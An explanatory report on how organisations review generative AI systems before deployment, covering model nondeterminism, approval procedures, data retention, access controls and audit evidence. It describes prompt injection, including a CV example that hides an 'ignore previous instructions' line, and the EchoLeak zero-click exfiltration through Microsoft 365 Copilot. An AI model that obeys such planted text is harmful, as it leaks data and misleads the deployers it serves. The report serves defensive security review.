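# Security review of generative AI deployments: what reviewers confirm before approval and what they cannot verify

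## What is a security review of a generative AI system, and who carries it out?

A security review of a generative AI system is an examination that an organisation carries out before using the system, to decide whether to approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The organisation that will use the system, called the deployer, runs the review with staff from its security, privacy, legal and procurement teams. They work with a business owner, the manager whose department wants the system and who will answer for its use. Much of the process comes from older reviews of purchased software. It is harder to apply to generative AI because reviewers also need to know how a model behaves, and that behaviour was not programmed line by line.

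### How a model produces an answer

A generative model produces text, images or other material in response to a request. Most workplace systems use large language models, which work mainly on text. A large language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting how a passage continues. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

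The software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same request can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely token, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Even then, the answers often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test that asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

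The cause was the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers up. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on one trial workload.

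Only whoever runs the servers can make that change. A customer of a hosted service may not even control the temperature. The Chinese model provider DeepSeek has warned that the temperature setting has no effect on its reasoning model and triggers no error, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam.

Varied answers can also make a model's range of outputs look wider than it is. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial services for six numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each. One service returned only eight different tickets, and the most varied returned 93. In 200 fair draws, the chance of even one repeated ticket is about one in 703. Żatuchin could not establish the cause of the repetition, though providers may have returned stored answers in some cases. Still, a reviewer who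 gets five different replies to the same prompt has learned little about what else the model might produce.

### One stream of text

An application usually joins its standing instructions, the user's question and any relevant documents into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this matters for security because a language model only predicts the next token and does not separate commands from data. A conventional database can keep the two apart, so that it never executes the data users supply.

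Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the model reads, causing the model to follow an outsider's instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. Without accessing that system, one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a similar weakness in older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks there may never be one. Developers can mark which text is data, or train a model to give its instructions priority. Both measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

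The stakes are higher with agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records, as well as producing text. David C advises assuming that an attacker who gets an agent to read their text could do anything that direct access to its tools would allow. He also passes on the design rule that while a model is processing material from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has.

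### Who controls the model, the application and the data

A deployer may get its model through several companies. A model provider trains the model and supplies it as a service or as downloadable weights. An application provider builds a product on a model, often another company's. The customer uses the product and is the deployer for the purposes of a review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a catalogue of security controls, has separate guidelines for each of these roles. There are four common forms of deployment, which differ in who controls each part of the system.

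| Deployment | Model | Application | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought assistant | The supplier chooses it; the supplier or another company runs it | The application provider builds and runs it; the deployer adjusts settings | The deployer decides what staff may enter; the supplier processes it |
| Product built on a provider's interface | The deployer picks it; the provider or a cloud platform runs it | The deployer or its contractor designs it | The deployer selects what reaches the model; the provider processes it |
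| Model on the deployer's own machines | The deployer runs weights that someone else usually trained | The deployer | The deployer |
| Agent with tools | Any of the arrangements above | A platform often supplies the machinery; the deployer sets tools and limits | The agent fetches data itself, within the permissions it has |

A purchased assistant may not look like a chatbot. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* gives the example of a scheduling application that drafts meeting agendas. Its example of a product built on a provider's interface is a customer-support chatbot that draws on the company's own documents and calls Anthropic's Claude model through Amazon's cloud. AWS also points out that a model does not enforce rules about who may see which data, so the application has to filter records by the user's permissions before any of them reach the model.

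The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, proposes who is responsible for each part of an AI system. A customer that buys a finished AI application has no duties in the model layer, and the framework lists "limited visibility into model behavior" among the risks. A customer that builds on a provider's interface has to evaluate the model it picks. One that runs open weights on rented or owned machines is responsible for everything, including the model's safety. Running open weights gives a deployer real control over where its data goes and when the model changes, but far less insight into what training put into the weights.

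CoSAI grades agents' autonomy from L0, where the system only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. As the level rises, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves from the user towards the application developer, and at L4 and L5 the supplier of the agent platform shares it. The deployer is responsible for setting the limits at every level.

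CoSAI divides up responsibility for a hypothetical case in which a customer chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the cloud platform for isolating one customer's systems from another's. The application developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the records. The deployer is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach. This allocation is sensible, but it is an industry group's proposal, and CoSAI leaves the penalties to law and contract. People outside the supply chain may also ignore it. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity,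 but it lost and had to pay the passenger about 812 dollars.

### From request to decision

The draft *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) from Georgia Tech, an American university, is one of the more detailed written procedures for running a review. Suppose the university's human resources office wants an AI assistant to summarise job applications.

The review begins when the office fills in a central intake form. Georgia Tech asks for the tool's exact edition and licence, not just its brand name, as well as where it runs, how staff will reach it, what data will go in, whether the office will combine datasets, and how people will oversee the output. Other organisations use this stage to identify who is involved. The State of Indiana's *AI Use Case Questionnaire* (2026) has fields for the business owner, technical lead, security contact, agency privacy officer and budget holder.

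The next step is risk tiering, which decides how much scrutiny the request gets. Georgia Tech checks whether its specialists have already accepted the same combination of edition, access route and data type. If they have, the request clears quickly. Otherwise it waits until the specialists have met. Maryland's tiers depend more on consequences. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Request Software or Technology* sets out four levels, from minimal risk to uses that the state bans. A system that predicts crime hotspots and allocates police counts as high risk there even if it uses only public data. Summarising job applications would probably get close attention under either scheme, because it involves personal data and could affect someone's employment.

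Then the specialists gather evidence. At Georgia Tech, the cybersecurity team leads, assessing the technology and writing the risk profile. Procurement checks the contract's terms on deleting data and using it to train models. Data stewards, who look after particular categories of the university's information, decide which categories the tool may receive. If sensitive personal data is involved, the privacy team helps with a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people the data describes. Lawyers advise on regulation, intellectual property and exceptions to supplier agreements. Kennesaw State University's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), also from Georgia, lists an AI governance committee as the primary contact instead of the security team.

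Riskier uses also call for testing. Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) describe a test plan that includes methods and results and covers accuracy, bias, privacy, robustness and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Agencies would have to state the pass marks they used before deployment and which changes, such as a new model, would require retesting. Oregon was still drafting the detailed specifications in June 2026. Maryland sometimes asks for a small proof of concept first.

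At Georgia Tech, approval applies only to a specific edition of a tool, used with specific data by specific users for a specific purpose. The university calls this the approved scope. The human resources office, for example, could not rely on a research laboratory's approval of the same assistant. A refused applicant can resubmit with new safeguards or better contract terms, appeal to the governance committee, and finally appeal to executive sponsors. In Maryland, a high-risk system may get conditional approval that requires continuous monitoring.

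Some AI systems and features do not go through this review. Georgia Tech applies separate automation rules to agents that work with little or no human oversight. When a supplier adds AI features to software the university already uses, reviewers must vet them before anyone turns them on. But Maryland lets state agencies use such additions to approved software immediately, without a new review, subject to its general AI policy.

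### Three kinds of claim

Throughout this process, reviewers are judging claims, and the claims differ in what they are about.

Some of the claims under review concern the supplier's organisation, such as that it reports breaches promptly or keeps customers' data out of training. Others concern the system's configuration, meaning how this installation is set up, what it logs, and which records and tools it can reach. The rest concern model-side behaviour, meaning what the model does with its inputs, as distinct from what the surrounding software permits.

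Claims about the job-application assistant can concern the organisation that supplies it ("an independent auditor has examined the supplier's security"), its configuration ("the assistant can read applications but cannot change a candidate's status") or its behaviour ("the model will ignore instructions hidden in a CV"). Each could be true while the other two are false, so even a flawless audit of the supplier provides almost no evidence about whether the model will ignore hidden instructions.

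Oregon's list can be sorted the same way. Third-party certification and a promise to report breaches within 24 hours concern the organisation, private network connections and logging concern configuration, and adversarial testing and known limits mostly concern behaviour. Zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps nothing once a session ends, fits more than one category because Oregon defines it as both a contractual and a technical arrangement. The deployer can read the contract and perhaps see a setting on its own screen, but it has to rely largely on the supplier or an auditor to know what happens on the supplier's servers.

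A document's form is a poor guide to the kind of claim it supports. CoSAI classes both model cards and interface specifications as "technical" evidence. A model card, or system card, is a provider's published report on a model's tests, limits and known failures, so it is evidence about how the model behaves. An interface specification describes how software connects to the model and gives little information about what the model will do.

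The methods of checking differ too. A reviewer can often inspect configuration directly, at least on the deployer's side. For claims about the organisation, the reviewer usually relies on someone else's inspection. Behaviour can only be sampled, and samples can mislead. When Żatuchin asked xAI's grok-4.5 for six random numbers, the most common set made up 8% of the answers; when the request mentioned a lottery, one set made up 72%. A test that used only one of these wordings would have missed the other result.

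Reviewers can sometimes rely on a configuration claim instead of a behavioural one. If nobody can promise that the model will ignore hidden text, the deployer can make sure a person reads each application before its summary is used to advance or reject the candidate. This is a compensating control, a safeguard outside the model that limits the harm if the model misbehaves, though the model may still write a misleading summary. David C similarly recommends fixed, non-AI limits on what a system can do over relying on filters that try to keep malicious text out.

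### How common reviews are

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026, reports that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of those surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and roughly a third had no process.

The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries between late August and the start of October 2025, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. The previous year's figure comes from a different, smaller group of 321 respondents, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). Because the survey did not follow the same organisations from one year to the next, some of the 27-point rise may reflect who answered, though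 a change that large probably has other causes too.

The World Economic Forum asked a yes-or-no question, so it is harder to know what respondents meant by a process. A yes could describe Georgia Tech's sequence of specialists or a one-page form that everyone has passed. It does not show whether every tool goes through the process, whether reviewers can refuse one, or whether they test the model at all. An organisation that collects its suppliers' security certificates but never examines a model's behaviour could truthfully have answered yes.

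## What do reviewers check about data, access and contracts?

A deployer can answer many questions about the supplier and the configuration before anyone tests the model. Reviewers ask where the organisation's data will go, what the system will be able to access, and what the supplier has agreed to in writing.

### Where the data goes

An application adds its own material to each request, including earlier conversations and tool call results, so reviewers need to establish what enters the prompts. A deployer that builds the application can capture and read complete requests during a trial, but one that buys an assistant may have only the supplier's data-flow diagram and a list of connected sources. If a human resources office asked for approval to process CVs, and the reviewer found that the assistant also searched the office's mailbox, which contains medical notes and grievances, the reviewer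 would have good reason to refuse until the office disconnected the mailbox.

Training on customers' prompts matters because their contents may end up in a model's weights, where they are hard to remove and could surface in another customer's answer. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while consumer users choose in their settings, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A reviewer therefore needs to see the contract for the exact edition that staff will use. A reviewer would typically refuse a consumer account, since the employer cannot enforce a setting that each employee controls. For a business account, the reviewer also needs to ask who could change the default.

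Reviewers find it harder to learn who at the supplier can read the data. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven, but in an earlier privacy suit OpenAI argued that its terms and privacy policy had expressly told users it might disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If the terms permit outside access, the customer has little to complain about later, so reviewers should read the business contract and the supplier's rules for support staff and for people who check for abuse. If a supplier can't say whether contractors may read prompts, that is reason enough to keep applicants' health details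 away from it.

The location of data can decide whether a public body or a company under strict privacy laws approves a deployment. OpenAI (2025) told a New York court that customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, could choose where the infrastructure serving them was located. A region setting on the deployer's screen and a matching contract term are decent evidence of that location. Both should cover processing as well as storage, because a deployer whose rules keep personal data in the country would have to refuse a supplier that promised only to store it there. The reviewer should also ask whether support staff log in from other countries.

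The same questions apply to the supplier's own suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to evaluate the whole supply chain, including companies that an AI provider relies on. A reviewer can ask for a list of subcontractors, what each one receives, and how much notice the customer gets before the supplier adds another. The answers sometimes contradict the main contract. For example, an assistant's supplier might promise to delete everything within a week while its model provider keeps requests for 30 days. The reviewer should withhold approval until the retention periods match.

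Hosted services usually hold many customers' data on shared machines, so reviewers ask what stops one customer's documents from appearing in another's answers. The supplier can describe its design and provide an auditor's findings, but a deployer can rarely test the separation by attacking it without the supplier's permission. A typical reason for refusal would be that the supplier keeps every customer's documents in a single search index and doesn't clearly explain how it filters the results.

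### How long the supplier keeps it

A supplier's retention period usually varies by product, plan and settings. OpenAI said in 2025 that it removes a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days of someone deleting it, so the 30-day limit doesn't apply to conversations nobody deletes. On the Team plan, each user decides whether to keep conversations, and on the Enterprise plan, the customer's administrators decide. OpenAI removes API requests from its logs after 30 days, but how long it keeps the data an application needs to resume a task depends on the features and settings the customer uses. It keeps neither the logged requests nor this data for customers on its zero data retention service.

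Reviewers can check retention periods in the contract and in the administrator's settings. If the human resources office has to delete unsuccessful applications after six months, reviewers would probably refuse the Team plan, because a user who forgot to delete the applications could leave them stored for years.

For every product except the zero-retention service, OpenAI made an exception for data it was legally required to keep. A 2025 court order showed how much that exception could cover. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be more likely to delete their conversations. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge, declined in January to order OpenAI to preserve the logs wholesale. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May after the publishers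 asked again, required OpenAI to set aside all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require deletion.

The next day OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, writing that the order forced it to disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments". She refused, and on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). In its objection to Stein, OpenAI had called its data commitments to API customers "ironclad", but a footnote to the next sentence quoted its policy of removing API data after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". OpenAI was probably keeping to its published terms throughout, but those terms did not guarantee customers that their data would be deleted after 30 days.

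According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, but not Enterprise, the Edu plan for universities, or customers using the zero-retention API. Two companies could both have been paying for ChatGPT at work and only one been covered by the order, which is a good argument for reviewing exact editions, as Georgia Tech does. The Enterprise exemption depended on Wang, who clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded it, and another judge might decide otherwise. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve.

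Some of the affected organisations may never have dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI told the court that legal research services send customers' queries through its API and rely on its retention policies in their dealings with those customers. Unless such a service had a zero-retention agreement, a law firm's queries would have stayed on OpenAI's servers past the usual 30 days. OpenAI argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the preserved material would not involve their claims.

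The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The exception depended on where the request came from, so choosing a European server did not exempt an American customer's logs. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

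In October 2025 OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September. The data probably starts in April because of the 30-day delay, since chats users deleted in mid-April could still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived. The company said only a small legal and security team could open the data and that it would not hand any of it over "at this time".

In January 2026, in a related dispute in the same litigation, Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had considered privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the material. Removing names protects companies less than individuals, because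 a company's secrets may be in the text itself.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs. That is also an allegation, but suppliers face legal pressure both to keep data and to delete it. A reviewer can't negotiate away a court order, so for data that must be deleted once it has served its purpose, the practical choices are to use a zero-retention service or to leave the data out of prompts.

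### Who and what can get in

Reviewers can do many of the access checks on a trial installation. To test sign-on, they connect the product to the organisation's login system, disable a test account and see whether that account loses access. Many reviewers would refuse a product that has only its own passwords, because former employees might still be able to log in.

The reviewer next tests whether users' permissions apply to document search. The reviewer creates two accounts, gives only one of them access to a file containing an invented fact, and asks the assistant about that fact from both. It's worth then withdrawing the first account's access and asking again, because a search index may hold an old copy of the file or its access rules. If the second account gets the answer, the reviewer should refuse the connection to the document store, even if the rest of the product works well.

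An agent needs its own identity in the deployer's systems so that anyone reading the records can tell its actions from an employee's. The reviewer checks which account the agent uses, what that account can access, when its credentials expire and how quickly someone can revoke them. The reviewer has good grounds to refuse approval if the agent runs on an administrator's password or on a key that several programs share.

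Reviewers check what an agent can do as well as what it can read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates access control, which governs the data an agent may use, from what it calls action control. Action control applies when the agent acts, and governs what it may infer, which tools it may call and what it may do with them. In practice, the reviewer checks whether the task needs each tool. An assistant that summarises applications has to read them, but it does not need to send email or change a candidate's status. If the supplier cannot switch those tools off, the reviewer can refuse the product or insist on a separate account without the rights to use them.

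Logs should record inputs, outputs and actions. A reviewer can check this by running a trial task and trying to reconstruct it from the log, including which documents the system retrieved and which tools it called. A log that holds only the final answer is a reason to refuse an agent with significant powers, because many failures would be impossible to investigate. A deployer that chooses zero retention at the supplier will need to keep its own records, which contain the same sensitive material as the prompts.

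Those records can also end up in court. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, say companies that use AI should list their prompts, outputs and retention settings. They also recommend systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company that can do this has a better chance of persuading a judge to accept a narrow order.

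### EchoLeak

Reviewers put this much effort into checking what a model can access because they cannot count on it to behave well when someone is trying to mislead it. In June 2025, the start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. An outsider could plant instructions in an email, and Copilot could follow them and send internal data outside the organisation without the user clicking on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that emails, spreadsheets and chats were at risk.

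This was a prompt injection, and Microsoft had tried to prevent such attacks at several points. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the protections failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers attackers so many openings. A rule that Copilot may open only what its user may open would not have solved the problem either, because the user was entitled to the data but Copilot could pass it to someone who wasn't.

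In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) attributes such thefts to a "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. The job-application assistant will always meet the first two conditions, since it holds personal details and reads CVs from strangers. If it cannot send anything out, a malicious CV might still produce a misleading summary, but an attacker could not use it to steal the other applications, even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction. Reviewers would not have the same assurance with a better-behaved model that has email and web access.

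Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and customers had nothing to install, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The company said the flaw had not affected any customers. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a US government assessment from June 2025 that lists no exploitation. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards institute NIST rated it 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft assumed the harm could spread beyond Copilot itself.

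The repair took about five months, which Gruss called very slow for a problem of this kind. Aim found the flaw in January and reported it. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Aim withheld its findings until the repair was finished. A reviewer who approved Copilot that March could have had all the right documents but no way to know about the flaw or fix it. Limiting what Copilot could access was about the only protection available to the customer.

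Similar flaws have followed. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which exposed emails and authentication codes, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). In August Microsoft patched another flaw that Varonis had found, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). A reviewer could reasonably expect more such flaws.

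Cleaning up file permissions before introducing an AI assistant may be the most useful preparation. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* describes small IT teams that had planned to do this after introducing Copilot. Their document libraries were open to too many people, but this had caused little trouble while nobody searched there. An assistant searches everything its user can open, so those overly broad permissions determine how much a single flaw can expose. A reviewer can make the cleanup a condition of approval.

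### What the supplier agrees to

Some protections exist only in the contract. A no-training clause should cover prompts, outputs, uploaded files and users' feedback, and it should bind subcontractors. Reviewers often have to look for exceptions to the clause elsewhere in the document. A typical reason to refuse approval is that the supplier reserves a right to use customer data "to improve its services" and will not exclude training. After the OpenAI order, it also makes sense to ask the supplier to notify the customer, where the law allows, when a court or government demands the customer's data.

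Audit rights let the customer ask for evidence or sometimes inspect the provider directly. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and track whether the provider corrects critical findings. If a provider offers neither a report nor any right to ask questions, the reviewer has nothing to assess.

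Incident clauses set how soon the supplier must report a breach, and a supplier that will not commit to a deadline may fail the review. The definition of an incident gets less attention than the deadline but can matter more, because many clauses apply only once someone has gained access to customer data. Microsoft found no affected customers, so such a clause would probably never have required it to tell anyone about EchoLeak. A deployer with sensitive data could also ask for notice of serious unpatched flaws, but suppliers can fairly object that telling thousands of customers about a flaw before fixing it would alert attackers.

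A supplier can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the test results in the review file would then be from a different system. The contract should specify how much notice the customer gets and how the supplier will identify the new version. For a tool that affects people's employment, a reviewer could reasonably refuse terms that allow changes without notice.

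Liability terms determine who pays for losses. Reviewers and lawyers check the cap on the supplier's liability, any exclusions, and whether the supplier will cover third-party claims. If a tool costs a few thousand dollars a year and handles tens of thousands of applicants' records, a cap equal to one year's fees would cover very little of the cost of a serious breach. The deployer would still be answerable to the applicants, much as Air Canada was to its passenger.

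### Which answers a deployer can test

In most of these checks, the deployer can test some things itself, read about others in documents, and must take the rest on trust. The table separates these three groups for a hosted service.

| Check | Can test | Can read | Must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of prompts | Complete requests, if the deployer builds the application | Data-flow diagram | What a bought assistant adds out of sight |
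| Training | Whether the setting is off | No-training clause | That the data stays out of training |
| Retention | Whether deleted chats leave the deployer's own view | Periods and legal exceptions | That logs and backups disappear on time |
| Supplier's staff and subcontractors | Nothing | Access rules and subcontractor list | Who actually opens the data |
| Location | The region setting | Contract term | Where each request runs |
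| Separation of customers | Very little | Design description and auditor's findings | That the separation holds |
| Sign-on and user permissions | Trial accounts with different rights | Setup guide | That updates will not break them |
| Agent's credentials and tools | Rights granted in the deployer's systems | Tool descriptions | How the supplier protects stored credentials |
| Logs | Whether a trial task can be reconstructed | List of recorded events | That the supplier's log is complete |
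| Incidents and model changes | Nothing in advance | Notice clauses | That the supplier will notice and report them |
| Liability | Nothing | Cap and exclusions | That the supplier could pay |

A deployer that finds the last column unacceptable for its most sensitive data can run open weights on its own machines instead.

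## What do questionnaires, certificates and audit reports prove?

Deployers usually rely on documents for what they cannot test themselves, and suppliers now offer more of these documents. Until August 2026, the published policy of Cursor, an AI coding tool, listed only a SOC 2 Type II audit report. Cursor then added three certificates that month, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, according to ConductAtlas (2026). All four documents are based on outside reviews, but only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to try to make the AI misbehave. The other three mostly cover how the company is run.

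### A supplier's own answers

A questionnaire is the easiest evidence to obtain. The reviewer sends questions, and someone in the supplier's compliance or sales team answers them, often by reusing answers written for earlier customers. Usually nobody outside the supplier checks the answers. They still record what the supplier claimed and when, and if the contract refers to them, the deployer may have a remedy when one proves false.

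Specific questions get more useful answers. A supplier could truthfully say that it red teams its model if two engineers once spent an afternoon testing a version it has since retired. The reviewer would learn more by asking which version the supplier tested, when, how many attacks it tried and how many worked. For the job-application assistant, the reviewer could ask how often hidden text in a CV changed the summary. A supplier that hasn't run this test will probably describe its policy instead of giving a number.

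The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is a standard set of questions that lets a supplier answer once for many customers. One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and a supplier could truthfully answer yes almost regardless of how its model behaves. The questionnaire also has a section where the supplier justifies its answers and provides evidence. Reviewers should probably read that section first, because a bare yes gives them nothing to follow up. Deployers can use the questions to assess a supplier themselves, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025).

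### SOC 2 reports

To produce a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria published by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and signs an opinion. The supplier chooses and pays the firm, and writes the description of the system being examined.

A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Suppose the supplier promises to close employees' accounts on the day they leave. For Type I, the auditor confirms that a suitable procedure exists. For Type II, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left during the period and check when each account was closed. Type II is much better evidence, although a new company may only have had time to get a Type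 I.

If two of those 25 accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor lists the delay as an exception, and the supplier's management usually adds a response. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for the lapse, so a reviewer who reads only the opinion may miss the exception. The delay probably matters much more if the account belonged to an engineer who could open customers' prompts than if it belonged to a marketing assistant.

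The scope of a SOC 2 report causes more trouble than the exceptions. Every report covers security, but the supplier decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and which system the report covers. A company that has sold recruitment software for ten years could have an excellent report on that software and none on the AI assistant it added last spring. The report may also leave out subcontractors' controls. If it leaves out the model provider's, the reviewer needs a separate report from the provider. The report usually lists controls that customers have to operate themselves, and the auditor's conclusions assume that they do.

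Rune Kvist, who co-founded the company behind AIUC-1, told VentureBeat in 2025 that SOC 2 "doesn't say anything about AI". He was selling an alternative, but SOC 2's criteria are indeed general. A supplier can still include a control that matters for AI, such as one that keeps customers' prompts out of training data. A Type II auditor would then test that control, which would give the deployer some independent evidence for a promise it otherwise has to take on trust. But the auditor would have no reason to test whether the model follows instructions hidden in a CV.

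### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle security risks. The organisation assesses its own risks and decides how to treat them. It compares its choices with a reference list of 93 controls and writes a "statement of applicability" that records which controls it applies and why it left any out. A certification body then audits the system, normally returning every year and repeating the full audit every third year.

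A SOC 2 Type II report describes each test and its result, but an ISO certificate is often a single page. The reviewer should therefore ask for the statement of applicability and check the scope printed on the certificate, because a certificate that covers "the operation of the London office" provides little evidence about servers in Virginia.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The organisation sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and considers how its systems could affect people. The certificate covers this management system, not a model. A supplier might test its assistant and find that it obeys hidden instructions in one CV out of fifty. The supplier could record the risk, have a manager accept it, schedule another review in six months and keep its certificate. The standard still has some value, since a supplier without such a system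 might never have run the test. But the certificate does not show the result, so the customer would have to ask for it.

The quality of the certifying body also matters. Mark Thirwell of BSI, the British standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers as companies rushed to offer AI audits. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it benefits when customers avoid cheaper rivals, but the concern is reasonable. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including specialised knowledge of AI, according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2025). A reviewer can check whether a national accreditation body has approved the certifier. If none has, the certificate may be little stronger as evidence than the supplier's own claims.

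### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix deals with models much more directly. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a Model Security domain with 13 controls. This domain dates from the first version, in July 2025, although some trade coverage called it new.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) list the steps an auditor should take for each control at a company that trains models. Five of the model security controls are most relevant to whether a reviewer can trust claims about a model.

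MDS-05 requires the provider to validate that its documentation matches the current model. A system card may be the only evidence of behaviour a deployer receives, and it is of little use if it describes an old version. The auditor reviews the validation procedure, including what happens after an update, and checks that it covers safety as well as performance. The auditor also inspects the scope of the validation, the test environment and the success criteria. One step is to assess the provider's framework "to ensure Model/System Card consistency with the Model implementation". A thorough auditor might therefore run the model and compare the results with the card, but the step does not require this, and an auditor who found orderly validation records could reasonably stop there.

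MDS-06 covers adversarial analysis, the study of how someone might attack the model. The auditor checks that the provider has done this for each model, based on the model's design, training data and intended uses. The analysis should cover prompt injection, poisoned training data and attempts to extract information, and rank the attacks by feasibility, likelihood and impact. The provider then simulates the most important attacks, for example through red teaming, and the auditor verifies that it has done so.

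MDS-08 requires checksums, which are short strings that a cryptographic hash function computes from files of any size. Changing even one number in a file almost certainly produces a different string, so a provider that records the checksum of a model's weights can recompute it later to check whether the weights have changed. The auditor examines how the provider generates and protects the checksums, and whether it compares them at least once a year and after any transfer. A deployer that downloads the weights can make the same comparison, but a customer of a hosted service can't because it never receives the file.

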